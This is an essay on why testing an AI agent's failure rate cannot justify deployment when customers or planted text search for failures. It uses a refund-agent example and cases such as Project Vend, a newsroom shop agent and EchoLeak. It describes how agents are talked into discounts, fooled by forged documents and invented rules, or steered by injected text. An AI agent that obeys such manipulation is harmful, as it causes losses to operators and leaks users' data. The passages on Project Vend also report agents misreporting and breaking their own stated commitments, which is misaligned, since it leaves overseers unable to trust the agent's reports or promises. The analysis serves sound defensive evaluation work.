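# Accepting the risk of AI agents when users and planted text search for their failures

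## Approving an agent by its failure rate

An AI agent is an AI system that can take actions through tools, such as issuing a refund or sending an email, as well as answer questions. Before deploying one, an organisation usually tests it on many sample tasks, counts how often it does something it must not do, and approves it if that happens rarely enough. Engineers have long judged some protection software similarly. This method treats failures as chance events, like burst pipes. But some of the people who use a public-facing agent would profit from its failure, and they can search for one. Suppose an online shop tests a new refund agent in 30,000 conversations and finds no wrongful refunds. Is that enough to approve the agent when some customers want it to fail?

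The failure rate of an agent is the share of runs, over a stated population of inputs, in which it does something it must not do. Frequency-based acceptance means approving a system because its estimated failure rate is below a set limit. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a careful version for agents in companies, which scores the agent together with the people who check its work. A team first fixes the rule for which cases go to a human reviewer, then tests the whole arrangement on cases that were not used to choose the rule. The team approves the arrangement only if a statistical lower bound on its success rate clears the target. In the paper's trial, on audits of patient records, one target was 76% correct and the final test had 375 cases. A shop whose agent pays out money will want a far stricter limit, which takes many more runs to test.

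### Faults as regions of the input space

A pump has a failure rate because its seals wear through at times nobody can predict exactly. Software does not wear, but it has a failure rate because the circumstances that activate its faults occur with some probability. Rushby (2009) pointed out in *Software Verification and System Assurance* that a software fault produces a failure with certainty whenever circumstances activate it. Some faults are activated by almost any input, while others need a very unusual combination of circumstances.

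*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) describes this idea in spatial terms. The input space is the set of all inputs that the system might meet. A fault is a region of that space, and a failure occurs when the system meets an input from that region. For the refund agent, one input is a whole conversation plus everything the agent reads during it, including the order record, the shop's returns policy, and any email or web page it opens. The usage profile, which reliability engineers call the "operational profile", is the probability distribution of the inputs that a system will meet in use.

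Agents need one refinement. Given the same input twice, an agent may act correctly once and wrongly the next time, so a fault region has no sharp edge. Each input has an elicitation probability, the chance that this one fixed input produces the failure on a single run. If P(x) is the probability that use selects input x, and q(x) is the elicitation probability of x, then

failure rate = sum over all inputs x of P(x) × q(x).

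Suppose the agent sometimes refunds both parcels when an order arrived in two and the customer returned only one. If 1 conversation in 5,000 concerns such an order, and the agent makes this mistake in a quarter of them, the fault adds 1 in 20,000 to the failure rate. A fault that occurs every time in a situation that comes up once in 20,000 conversations adds the same amount, so the two can't be told apart from the failure rate. The rate also changes when the customers change, even if the agent stays the same. Littlewood and colleagues conclude that, strictly speaking, a reliability figure describes a system together with its environment, not the system alone.

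### The rule of three

The shop cannot observe the failure rate directly. It has a sample of runs, and in this case a clean one. Call the true failure rate p. One run passes with probability 1 − p, so N independent runs all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^N = 0.05.

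Taking natural logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. If the failure rate were higher than 3/N, more than 95 out of 100 such test campaigns would have included at least one failure, so statisticians call 3/N a 95% upper bound. The 95% describes the testing procedure, not the probability that this particular agent is good enough, which would also depend on prior beliefs about the agent.

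The Canadian statistician Hanley published this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) urged surgeons to use it when they reported complication rates of zero for keyhole operations. None of the published series Eypasch examined contained a major injury to a blood vessel that led to the loss of a limb or death. By the rule, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% in the largest series and 12% in the smallest.

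The approximation is close. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) uses the exact bound, 1 − 0.05^(1/N), and reports that a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires about 2,995 error-free cases. The same formula gives 29,956 runs for a limit of 1 in 10,000. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, round this to 30,000 and give 46,000 for 99% confidence. Each further tenfold reduction in the limit requires ten times as many runs. Rushby puts the lowest software failure rate that can practically be measured this way at roughly 1 in 10,000. Regulators look for a rate of around one in a billion flight hours for an airliner's most serious failures, and he cites an estimate that the tests for this could take 114,000 years.

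If one of N runs fails, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/N, so the shop would need about 47,000 runs to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. If the developers fix the fault instead, they have changed the agent, and Chatrath and colleagues require a new test after any material change.

Testers can also go wrong by deciding during testing when to stop. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) applies the rule of three to agent conversations: after 150 in a row that brought up no new kind of decision, fewer than 2% of future conversations should bring one up, with 95% confidence. According to the paper, that confidence level is exact only if the number of runs is fixed in advance. A team that checks after every conversation and stops at the first stretch that looks long enough has a weaker guarantee than it thinks. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment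 Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive a bound that remains valid no matter when testers choose to stop. It limits the probability of meeting a kind of failure that has not yet appeared, so it suits agents that have already failed many times. They needed an average of 3,045 recorded coding-agent sessions to bring that bound below one in ten.

### The refund agent

The shop's agent will handle 100,000 conversations a month, and each wrongful refund costs 200 euros. The risk owner, who has the authority to accept the risk and is accountable for it, decides whether the agent goes live and has set a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 conversations. The agent had no failures in 30,000 test runs. By the rule of three, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 30,000, or 1 in 10,000, which just meets the limit. That means at most about 10 wrongful refunds a month, or 2,000 euros.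 A shop of that size can presumably tolerate this residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures are in place.

The 10 is an average, so some months will be worse. If failures occur by chance and independently of one another, a month with more than 20 wrongful refunds should come about once in fifty years, and a budget of 4,000 euros a month would nearly always cover the loss. The argument for approving the agent is sound if that assumption holds.

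### What the bound assumes

The step from 30,000 clean runs to 10 wrongful refunds a month needs four assumptions about use:

- The testers draw their inputs with the same probabilities as real use will.
- The runs are independent.
- The usage profile stays stable after the test.
- Nobody learns from a failure.

It also requires the testers to notice every failure when it happens, as Ladkin and Littlewood insist. That condition is easy to overlook now that many teams use a language model to mark the runs. If the marker misses half of the wrongful refunds, a clean record of 30,000 runs supports a limit of only 2 in 10,000, and the expected loss doubles. Better marking can fix this fault in the testing, whereas the four assumptions in the list concern the world in which the agent will work.

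*Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997) reserves the term "statistical testing" for tests in which a random process generates the cases, each with the probability it would have in actual use. The shop can approximate this by replaying a random sample of last year's conversations, much as an engineer designing a roof can consult decades of wind records. Honest customers will presumably mistype order numbers, misremember dates and confuse parcels about as often next year as they did last year. Testers can also concentrate on rare kinds of request if they correct for it afterwards. Li and colleagues do this by weighting each result by the input's probability in use divided by its probability in the test, which requires knowing that ratio.

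Ladkin and Littlewood say that the distribution of inputs in the new application must be identical to the one in the operating history, not just similar. Their example is critical software with a maintenance mode, switched on by one particular combination of inputs, in which the software routinely fails at its normal job. The supplier's operating history will usually contain no instance of this mode, since nobody thinks of maintenance as ordinary use. If the new application occasionally produces that combination, the software will occasionally fail, even though every other input matches the record. They also recall a case where developers had assured the assessors that a system did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly, which showed that it had inputs its developers did not know about. *A High-Level View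 of Safety and Cybersecurity* notes that testing shows "things are not bad where you looked", so it does provide some assurance.

The independence condition is less strict than it sounds. Littlewood and colleagues note that the mathematics still roughly holds when the chance of failure differs from one input to the next, and even when successive inputs are somewhat related. But counting the same evidence many times does make the result misleading. If the shop had made up its 30,000 runs by repeating 300 conversations a hundred times each, it would have learned very little about any other conversations. By the rule of three, 300 cases without a failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 100. Chatrath and colleagues therefore don't count repeated runs of one case as new cases, and they keep together cases that share a patient, a customer or a site. In live use, honest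 mistakes are already close to independent, because one customer's typing error does not make the next customer's more likely.

A stable profile is the least realistic assumption, even when nobody is trying to make the agent fail. A machine's chance of failure changes as it wears, but slowly and in a direction that engineers know, so they replace the part in time. Weather changes with the seasons, and the shop's traffic will change at Christmas and when it adds products that no archived conversation mentions. Anyone who watches the traffic can usually see these shifts, and the remedy is to test again; *Bellman Language Models* restarts its count whenever the mix of tasks changes. Li and colleagues write that if the chance of failure could change arbitrarily from one run to the next, past runs would provide no information about future ones, and no stopping rule could work.

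The assumption that nobody learns from a failure usually goes unstated because it is obviously true of wear and weather. A gust that tears off a roof doesn't make the next gust more likely to hit a weak spot. Honest customers do learn from failures, but rarely how to repeat them. A customer who receives a refund by mistake seldom knows what in the conversation caused it, and most wouldn't want to make it happen again. The failure therefore doesn't change the usage profile, and the next 100,000 conversations resemble the last 100,000.

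Littlewood and colleagues saw that all this changes with "deliberately malign attackers rather than merely randomly perverse nature". Attackers learn about the system, drop approaches that have failed and invent new ones, so inputs that once had practically no chance of occurring become steadily more likely. Security therefore never has the fixed operational profile that reliability calculations depend on, they argued. Ladkin and Littlewood briefly make the same point in a footnote to their maintenance-mode example. A malicious insider who knew the combination could keep the software out of action almost continually by triggering the same fault that an honest user would trigger only rarely.

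For an agent, this can happen in two ways. One is direct manipulation by a customer. Someone who wants a refund they aren't owed can word a request in the way that seems most likely to get one, watch how the agent responds, and adjust the next attempt. No archive of honest conversations contains such requests in the right proportion, and there may be no right proportion, since it depends on how well the attempts work. The same customer, or anyone who hears of it, can reuse a wording that has worked once, so the profile is no longer stable and the runs are no longer independent. The low failure rate then no longer limits the loss, because customers can search for a failure and repeat it.

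The other way is prompt injection, placing instructions in an agent's input to make it act against the wishes of its operator or user. It is "indirect" when the instructions arrive in content that the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The customer may be honest, but an outsider has written part of the input, perhaps weeks earlier, and chosen it for its effect on the agent. If the agent consults the same page in many conversations, one planted text enters all of them, and failures that the shop treated as separate accidents in its budget can arrive together. The 30,000 clean runs put no bound on how many of next month's 100,000 conversations will include such a text.

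## How search and repetition defeat a low failure rate

A customer who wants a wrongful refund from the shop's agent can try many times, choose what to try, and reuse a conversation that worked. Trying many times undermines the shop's reasoning least, because each try still has the chance of failure that the test measured. Choosing what to try and reusing a successful conversation both change that chance.

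### More tries

Let p be the chance that a single try brings about the failure. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

The calculation behind the rule of three, which testers use to interpret a clean record, also gives the number of tries an attacker needs to cause a failure. For an even chance of at least one failure, the attacker needs ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) tries, or roughly 0.69/p, where p is the failure rate. Suppose the agent's failure rate is exactly at the limit of 1 in 10,000 and the attacker samples blindly, sending requests like any other user's. The attacker then needs about 6,900 tries for an even chance of at least one wrongful refund. At five minutes each, that is 575 hours of typing to gain 200 euros.

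A program could type the messages. But blind tries add failures only in proportion to traffic, so 6,900 extra conversations add an expected 0.69 wrongful refunds. The failure rate is still 1 in 10,000, and a shop that counts its conversations can still budget for the loss. Budgeting is not enough if a single failure does lasting harm. If the agent could also email the customer list to a stranger, the shop would care whether that ever happened, and a program could easily make 6,900 tries.

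In practice the chance differs from one input to the next. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, give the general formula for k inputs with elicitation probabilities q1 to qk:

1 − (1 − q1) × (1 − q2) × … × (1 − qk).

In one study, another model wrote a large number of requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. The total risk could be high even when no single request was likely to elicit the information. For example, sending 10,000 requests that each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of working gives a 63% chance of at least one success.

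### Choosing the inputs

The agent's failure rate in the test was an average of elicitation probabilities, weighted by the usage profile P(x). An attacker has a different profile. If A(x) is the probability that the attacker tries input x, then

failure rate under attack = sum over all inputs x of A(x) × q(x).

The agent hasn't changed, so the elicitation probability q(x) of each input is the same as before. But the attacker chooses inputs with a high q(x) more often, which can raise the overall failure rate as far as the highest q(x) among the inputs the attacker can find.

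We learn little about that ceiling from a clean test. No single input can contribute more than the whole failure rate, so if the rate is at most 1 in 10,000, then q(x) is at most 1/10,000 divided by P(x). The agent can fail at most 1% of the time on an input that makes up 1 in 100 conversations, but it can fail every time on one that turns up less often than once in 10,000. Nearly all inputs are far rarer than that, since each is a whole conversation.

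Faults that add the same amount to the failure rate can therefore differ greatly in how useful they are to an attacker. A customer who can bring about the situation with two parcels gets a wrongful refund one time in four. A situation that is a quarter as common, but in which the agent always fails, adds just as much to the rate, and a customer who can bring it about gets a wrongful refund every time. If the agent instead had a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing in any conversation, an attacker would gain nothing by choosing the situation.

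Elicitation probabilities seem to vary widely in real models. Jones and colleagues estimated them by running each input 100 to 500 times and counting how often the behaviour appeared. Many requests that a model nearly always refused still produced the behaviour in a small share of runs, often below 1%. The few inputs with the highest probabilities often accounted for much of the total risk. However, the requests came from a fixed source, and nobody adjusted them in response to the model's answers.

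*CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2026) tested what such adjustment adds. The researchers started with 3,254 attack cases for agents and gave the models under test simulated tools, so that a wrong action could do no damage. They first sent stored cases to each model unchanged. In a second condition, another model turned cases into new tests over 3,200 rounds, and a record of earlier results guided the choice of what to try next. The same judge model scored both conditions. The unchanged cases produced almost no failures, while the search produced substantial failure rates in every model. After the search found a productive weakness involving malicious tools, it spent much of its remaining effort on variants of that weakness.

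The comparison doesn't separate the effect of feedback from the effect of rewriting, since the stored cases had neither. Zhang and colleagues also warn that their rates describe what the search found, not how often agents fail in deployment. The two profiles differ in the same way, so the shop can't use a search rate to estimate its ordinary losses or its own test result to estimate what a searcher will find.

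Suppose a customer who learns from each of the refund agent's replies can raise the chance of a wrongful refund to 1% per try. The customer now needs 69 tries, or a little under six hours, to have a 50% chance of getting one.

### Reusing what worked

After a first success, the attacker can reuse the input that worked instead of searching again. That input can work much more often than the search did. Suppose that 1 wording in 30 works 30% of the time and the others never work. A search among them succeeds on 1% of tries, but every success comes from a wording that works 30% of the time. If all the wordings worked 1% of the time, the search would take just as long, but the wording it found would work only 1% of the time.

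| What the customer does | Chance per try | Tries for an even chance | Expected gain per hour, at five minutes a try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples blindly | 0.01% | about 6,900 | 0.24 euros |
| Searches with feedback | 1% | 69 | 24 euros |
| Reuses a wording that works 30% of the time | 30% | 2 | 720 euros |

Anyone who has the wording can use it, including people who could never have found it themselves. The expected number of failures is the number of people, times the tries each of them makes, times the wording's success rate. If 200 people try the wording 10 times a month, the shop pays about 200 × 10 × 0.3 = 600 wrongful refunds, or 120,000 euros. It had expected to lose at most 2,000 euros and had set aside 4,000.

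Those 2,000 conversations are only about 2% of the month's traffic. If a is the share of conversations that use the wording, r its success rate and p the failure rate in all other conversations, then

observed failure rate = (1 − a) × p + a × r.

When a is 2% and r is 30%, the second term alone is 0.6%, or 600 failures a month, about 60 times the limit. The agent has not changed, and honest customers still encounter a failure no more than once in 10,000 conversations. Even four people using the wording ten times each would push the shop over its limit of 10 failures a month. The shop's forecast of one very bad month in fifty years no longer applies, because these 600 failures all have one cause.

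The figures of 200 people and 10 tries are invented, but banks have seen this kind of sharing. In August 2024, social-media users posted videos explaining how to exploit what they called a glitch at Chase bank's cash machines, and other customers copied them without having to search for the weakness themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that by the following spring the bank had won four federal lawsuits, recovered about $580,000 of the $660,000 it sought, and was suing people over smaller sums in state courts. Entrepreneur's *JPMorgan Chase Is Now Suing More Customers* reports that more than 1,000 customers received letters demanding repayment. The bank at least knew whose accounts the money had gone to, which helps with recovery and may deter some people, though evidently not all.

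### From an unknown weakness to an installed exploit

An exploit is a known, usable way of making a system fail. Peter Ladkin, who with Littlewood gave the example of the maintenance mode, sets out in *The Notion of Security Risk* how a weakness gets to that point. He is concerned with vulnerabilities that let someone cause a safety hazard on purpose, and he places them on five levels:

1. Nobody knows of the vulnerability.
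2. Someone knows of it, but no exploit is known.
3. An exploit exists.
4. There is also a way to get the exploit into the system.
5. The exploit is inside the system and only has to run.

Levels 4 and 5 matter only for attacks that alter the system from within. An attack that only uses services the system offers to everyone reaches its highest level once an exploit exists. The refund chat is such a service, so a customer needs only a wording that works.

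Ladkin writes more generally in the same chapter that the chance of harm stays at its accidental level until someone has an exploit, and then becomes "enormously higher". After that, 1 in 10,000 no longer describes the refund agent's risk. How much higher the chance becomes depends on who wants to use the exploit, and Ladkin doubts that engineers can give that a probability at all. He adds that even an exploit that was hard to develop can reach other people, because its owner can sell it or give it away.

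Ladkin suggests that every harmful use of a vulnerability passes through his levels, but with an agent, some of them can pass in an instant. A customer can go from level 1 to level 3 in one conversation by trying different wordings until one works, without knowing what is wrong with the agent. The shop therefore can't count on having time between someone noticing the weakness and being able to use it.

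His main example is a programmable device that cuts off a building's electricity when it detects a leakage current. Experience suggests that the device malfunctions once a year, and safety analysts accept the risk on that basis. An intruder then gets in through a smart meter and reprograms the device to malfunction. The staff notice and reset or replace it, but the next day the intruder does it again. A malfunction expected once a year now happens daily, and replacing the device doesn't help because the new one has the same weakness.

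In a companion chapter, *Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016*, Ladkin makes the same argument about a chemical reactor that should overheat no more than once a year. Daily overheating could shorten the life of the reactor and its materials so much that the existing safety analysis no longer holds. Each event can also make the next one more dangerous, so the yearly harm may be more than 365 times what the analysis allowed.

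### Hard cases

Random testing turns up some failures that an attacker can't trigger at will. For example, the refund agent might very occasionally pick the wrong order for reasons unrelated to what the customer wrote. The attacker then gains nothing by choosing or reusing a particular message and can only try more often. The frequency argument holds for such a failure, and a cap on conversations per customer limits how much any one person can take.

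It is hard to know whether a failure was bad luck. When a test run fails, the shop can rerun the same input many times. If 200 repeats produce no failures, the rule of three puts that input's probability of eliciting a failure below 1.5%, with 95% confidence. This is some evidence that the original failure was bad luck, but it doesn't show how often a slightly different wording that nobody has run would fail.

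A shop can limit repetition by blocking an input that has worked, but how much this helps depends on how fast the shop acts. Six hundred wrongful refunds a month are 20 a day, so if the shop blocks the wording after one day, it has already lost 4,000 euros, its whole monthly budget. The shop also has to notice the failure, and a wrongful refund can look just like a rightful one in the accounts. Where a single failure does the harm, as with the customer list, blocking the input afterwards is too late.

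Blocking a text that worked also doesn't stop the attacker from searching for another. At 1% per try, a new success takes 100 tries on average, and the attacker still earns about 24 euros an hour. If the shop has blocked only the exact text, a small variation may work immediately, because the same fault affects many similar inputs. If the shop has repaired the fault, the attacker must find another. The frequency argument regains some force only when each success costs more to find than it brings in.

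The last case has no attacker at the start. An honest customer gets a refund by mistake, finds it funny and posts the conversation. Together, the shop's honest customers make 100,000 blind tries a month, more than most attackers would. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, about ten of those tries produce a wrongful refund. If 1 in 100 of the customers who receive one posts the conversation, a candidate exploit appears in public roughly once a year. It may be a chance failure that nobody can reproduce, but readers can check that in a few minutes.

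In March 2024, a fault at the Commercial Bank of Ethiopia let customers withdraw more than they had in their accounts. The Associated Press (2024) reported that the fault came from a routine system update, not an attack. University students spread the news on social media, and customers made half a million transactions while the fault lasted. A local newspaper put the loss at $42 million. The fault was probably easy to trigger, so the case isn't evidence about rare failures, but it shows how quickly large numbers of customers with no technical skill can exploit an accidental fault.

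### When a low average still helps

If the shop halves the failure rate, half as many honest customers will stumble on a failure that they could post. A lower rate also means that blind search takes more tries. An even chance of finding a failure takes about 6,900 tries at a rate of 1 in 10,000, and about 69,000 at 1 in 100,000. Some would-be attackers will give up, particularly if each try costs money or needs a real order.

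In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson shows why the rarity of each failure may still not protect a system with many faults. He imagines a large product with a million bugs, each of which causes a failure once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. Together they cause a failure every 1,000 hours, so an attacker who can test for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug a year. A defender with 10 million hours finds some 10,000 of the million bugs, so the chance that the attacker's bug is among them is only about 1%. (Anderson gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, ten times what his assumptions yield.) The defender would have to find nearly all the bugs to be confident of finding the attacker's.

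Anderson then changes the assumptions. If only 1% of the bugs are useful to an attacker, the attacker needs a hundred times as many hours, or a hundred helpers. This rarity does protect the defender, though in his view attack still takes far fewer resources than effective defence. A single repair may also remove a large class of bugs, so the defender no longer has to find them one by one. The attacker's search then gets harder even if the failure rate hardly changes.

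Conversely, the failure rate can fall a long way while barely hindering an attacker. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, cites a 1984 study by Adams of nine large IBM software products. About a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. In Zhao's illustration, repairing a hundred such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while repairing one fault that shows up every five years prevents 0.2. Engineers who want a reliable product are right to repair the five-year fault first. But that leaves the hundred rarer faults in place, and an attacker who can produce the right circumstances at will can use any of them just as well as the five-year fault.

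The same reasoning applies to an agent's developers if they fix the failures that come up most often in ordinary conversations. Each fix lowers the failure rate but leaves the rare combinations that a searcher would look for. The results of Zhang and colleagues fit this. On a set of cases about risks in general, their search improved most on replay where replay had found almost no failures, so a near-zero failure rate on fixed cases did not show that a model would withstand a search.

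An agent with a higher failure rate can be the safer choice. Suppose one refund agent fails in 1 conversation in 1,000, whatever the customer writes. Another fails whenever a customer uses one particular wording, and only then, which happens in 1 in a million honest conversations. A test on honest conversations would strongly favour the second agent. Once the wording is public, 2,000 conversations by people who want a wrongful refund would cost the shop about 2 refunds with the first agent and 2,000 with the second. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate claim that needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning as well as an average.

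## Customers who manipulate agents and outsiders who plant instructions

Customers who manipulate an agent in the chat and outsiders who plant text for it to read can both make it fail, even if it rarely fails otherwise. A protection that stops one group may do nothing against the other.

| | Customer in the chat | Outsider who plants text |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Their own conversation | Any page, email or file the agent reads |
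| Cost per attempt | A few minutes, sometimes a real order | Writing and placing one text; extra readers cost nothing |
| Feedback after a failure | The agent's reply, within seconds | Often none |
| Gain per success | Usually one refund, discount or free item | Data or money from each person whose agent follows the text |
| Identifiability | High, if the shop checks accounts | Usually low |
| Ease of sharing | Anyone can copy a wording | One text reaches many people even if nobody shares it |
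| Who is harmed | Mainly the shop | Mainly other users |

An outsider who plants instructions gets no reply from the agent they target. If the agent is a commercial assistant, though, the outsider can often open an account, plant the text where their own assistant will read it, and revise it until it works. This is harder with an agent that runs only inside one company.

The outsider's attack can also succeed much less often than a customer's and still cause as many failures. Suppose the refund agent reads a certain product review in 2% of its 100,000 monthly conversations, and a text planted there works 5% of the time. That one text causes 100 failures a month. A customer whose wording works 30% of the time would need more than 330 conversations to cause as many.

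Manipulative customers and outsiders also want different failures. An outsider gains nothing when an honest customer receives a refund they weren't owed, but gains if the agent sends a legitimate refund to the wrong bank account or reveals the customer's address. A test that counts only undeserved refunds would miss both of these failures.

In *Risky-Bench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents against both manipulative users and planted text in simulated food delivery, in-store services and travel booking. They altered ordinary tasks to make the agent break a particular safety rule, with 50 tasks for each type of attack in each setting. In the in-store tasks, Google's Gemini 3 Flash broke the rule more than 40% of the time when the attack came in the user's message, and 14% of the time when it came in content from the environment, such as a product description. The gap is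 rough because the attacks differed and 14% of 50 tasks is only seven. If it held in live use, planted text would cause more failures than manipulative customers once it reached about three times as many conversations as they did.

### Shop agents in an office and a newsroom

In *Project Vend*, the AI company Anthropic let an agent run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent used Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have long since surpassed. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, who were Anthropic staff. These customers talked it into issuing numerous discount codes, which many other people then used to get their own prices lowered. The agent also gave away goods, from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube.

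Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts this took, but the staff clearly repeated it. After one employee questioned the discounts, the agent said it would stop offering codes, then started again within days. The steepest loss came without manipulation, when the agent bought metal cubes and priced them below cost because it had quoted prices without doing any research. The agent refused requests for sensitive goods and for instructions on making harmful substances, but those refusals didn't show how it would handle a request for a discount.

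The later report on Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item and collect payment before ordering. A second agent, the CEO, supervised its financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the drop in discounts overstates the improvement, because the CEO tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up the whole price instead of part of it. The CEO also approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them.

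Anthropic attributes some of the fall in discounts to better prompts, but also says staff had grown tired of pressing for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. A failure rate can therefore fall because people have lost interest in looking for that kind of failure.

In November 2025, Anthropic gave the Wall Street Journal's newsroom the agent for three weeks. Joanna Stern's account, also published in the Greek newspaper To Vima, is a rare record of how much effort it took to manipulate the agent. The agent kept to its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then the newsroom let in nearly 70 journalists. One of them persuaded the agent to give away its goods for a day, which took hours and more than 140 messages. A colleague then invented a company rule, and the agent set every price to zero and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

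After a week, the newsroom switched to the second-phase version with its supervising agent. It refused requests for lower prices until the first journalist returned with forged documents and everything became free again. The experiment ended when Andon Labs, which had built the shop with Anthropic, shut the agent down.

If a tester counts a conversation as one run, those 140 messages may amount to a single try. A limit on conversations per customer would not have slowed the journalist down. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that the accumulating messages and instructions may have made it harder for the agent to keep track of its goals. If so, a test made up of short conversations would miss the weakness. A single success also changed the prices for the whole newsroom, so everyone else gained without making an attempt.

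Andon Labs had a better result in 2026, when about 25 journalists at Fortune tried to break a newer agent that was buying supplies for a conference. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that the agent refused to buy firearms and marijuana, and that a forged letter on hotel notepaper did not change its answer. Its failures were ordinary mistakes under dozens of simultaneous requests, when it lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it had not made. This is some evidence of progress, although Anthropic's staff had pressed their agent for months.

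It isn't always obvious whether a customer has manipulated an agent. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* describes a customer at another Andon Labs shop who offered to make a video about the shop in return for a discount. The agent agreed to give the customer a free sweatshirt instead. A human manager might have made the same deal for the publicity, so testers need to know what the owner counts as a failure before they can measure how often the agent fails.

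### Cases outside the experiments

In December 2023, a visitor to a California Chevrolet dealer's website got its chatbot to agree to sell him a new car for one dollar. He published the conversation and other people tried similar requests, but the dealer sold no car at that price and took the chatbot down. The chatbot could only talk, so its agreement didn't transfer any money or goods.

A British case from February 2026 came closer to a real loss. Hinojosa retells it in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, but the only evidence is a Reddit post by the owner of a small business. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the business's chatbot to create a discount and then to keep raising it. The discount began at 25% and reached 80%, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. The customer then ordered goods worth about £8,000. If that was the full price, the discount was worth about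 £6,400. The ordering system did not accept the chatbot's code, so the customer wrote it in the comments and paid a deposit. The owner noticed, cancelled the order and returned the deposit, and the customer threatened to sue.

In the Freysa contest of November 2024, the organisers gave an agent control of a pot of cryptocurrency, instructed it never to release the money, and charged players for every message. The first 481 messages failed, but the 482nd won the whole pot, about $47,000, and ended the round. By the rule of three, 481 failures in a row would put the chance of success below about 0.6% per message. But the messages were public, so players could study everyone else's failures before paying for another attempt.

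Many more people were harmed in 2026, when criminals used an AI-assisted support tool to take over Instagram accounts. Meta, which owns Instagram, reported 20,225 affected people to the state of Maine. According to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026), the breach began on 17 April and was discovered on 31 May, an average of roughly 450 accounts a day. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, cites Telegram messages, seen by the news site 404 Media, which suggest that the weakness had existed for several months. SecurityWeek reported that criminals shared videos and instructions. They also reportedly sold many well-known accounts.

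Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, describes the hackers as repeatedly tricking the chatbot. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, says instead that the AI tool worked as intended and that a bug in separate code let password-reset links go to email addresses that did not belong to the account. If Meta is right, the case is weak evidence about how easily people can manipulate a language model. It is still good evidence that attackers can repeat a failure once they find it, because an attacker who knew of the bug needed no luck or skill to use it again. Meta disabled the tool on the day it discovered the abuse.

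The letter also explains that the count is an upper limit because some of the people who reset a password this way may have been the rightful owners. The bug did them no harm. An owner who had lost access to an old email address could give a new one and get back into the account, and a tester who judged the run by its outcome would probably have marked it as a success. Thousands of runs with honest users might therefore have produced no recorded failures, even though the bug was active in some of them.

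### Text that outsiders plant

Many documented cases of indirect prompt injection are demonstrations by researchers, who have every reason to publish. One of the best known is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. The security firm Aim Security made it public in June 2025. An outsider could send an employee one email, and when the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could leak internal data to the outsider without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected. EchoLeak shows that one planted text could work in a widely used product, but it provides no data on losses or on how many attempts a criminal would have needed.

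Outsiders can also mislead an assistant with false content that contains no instructions. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* (2026) reports a finding by Ask Silver, a scam-checking service. Fraudsters had cloned the websites of two British retailers, Russell & Bromley and Dunelm, and ChatGPT cited the copies when users asked for shopping recommendations. As with prompt injection, the fraudster has to build only one site, and the assistant brings it to people who have never heard of it. Those people can still look at the site before they pay, but they may lose that chance if an agent makes the purchase for them.

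### The objection from the honest majority

Most customers are honest. Shops already put up with shoplifting and false returns and budget for both from experience. If only a few people in a thousand try to cheat the refund agent, the average failure rate might still describe the business well enough. Project Vend gives this objection some support, since weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared during its second phase even though staff could still fool the agent.

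How far the objection holds depends on the share of the loss that the few cause. As before, a is the share of conversations that use a working wording, r its success rate and p the failure rate elsewhere. Let c be the cost of a manipulated failure divided by the cost of an accidental one. The manipulators cause more than half of the loss when

a × r × c > (1 − a) × p.

For small a, this means a must exceed roughly p / (r × c). For the refund agent, p is 1 in 10,000 and r is 30%. If both kinds of failure cost 200 euros, c is 1 and the threshold is about 1 conversation in 3,000, or 33 a month. The threshold falls as the agent gets more reliable with honest customers. If it failed them only once in 100,000 conversations, three or four conversations a month with dishonest customers would be enough to cause most of the remaining loss.

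The loss may still be bearable. Thirty-three conversations produce about ten wrongful refunds, bringing the expected total to 4,000 euros a month. That uses up the shop's whole budget in an average month but doesn't ruin the shop. However, the number of manipulators may grow, since wording that wins refunds attracts more people.

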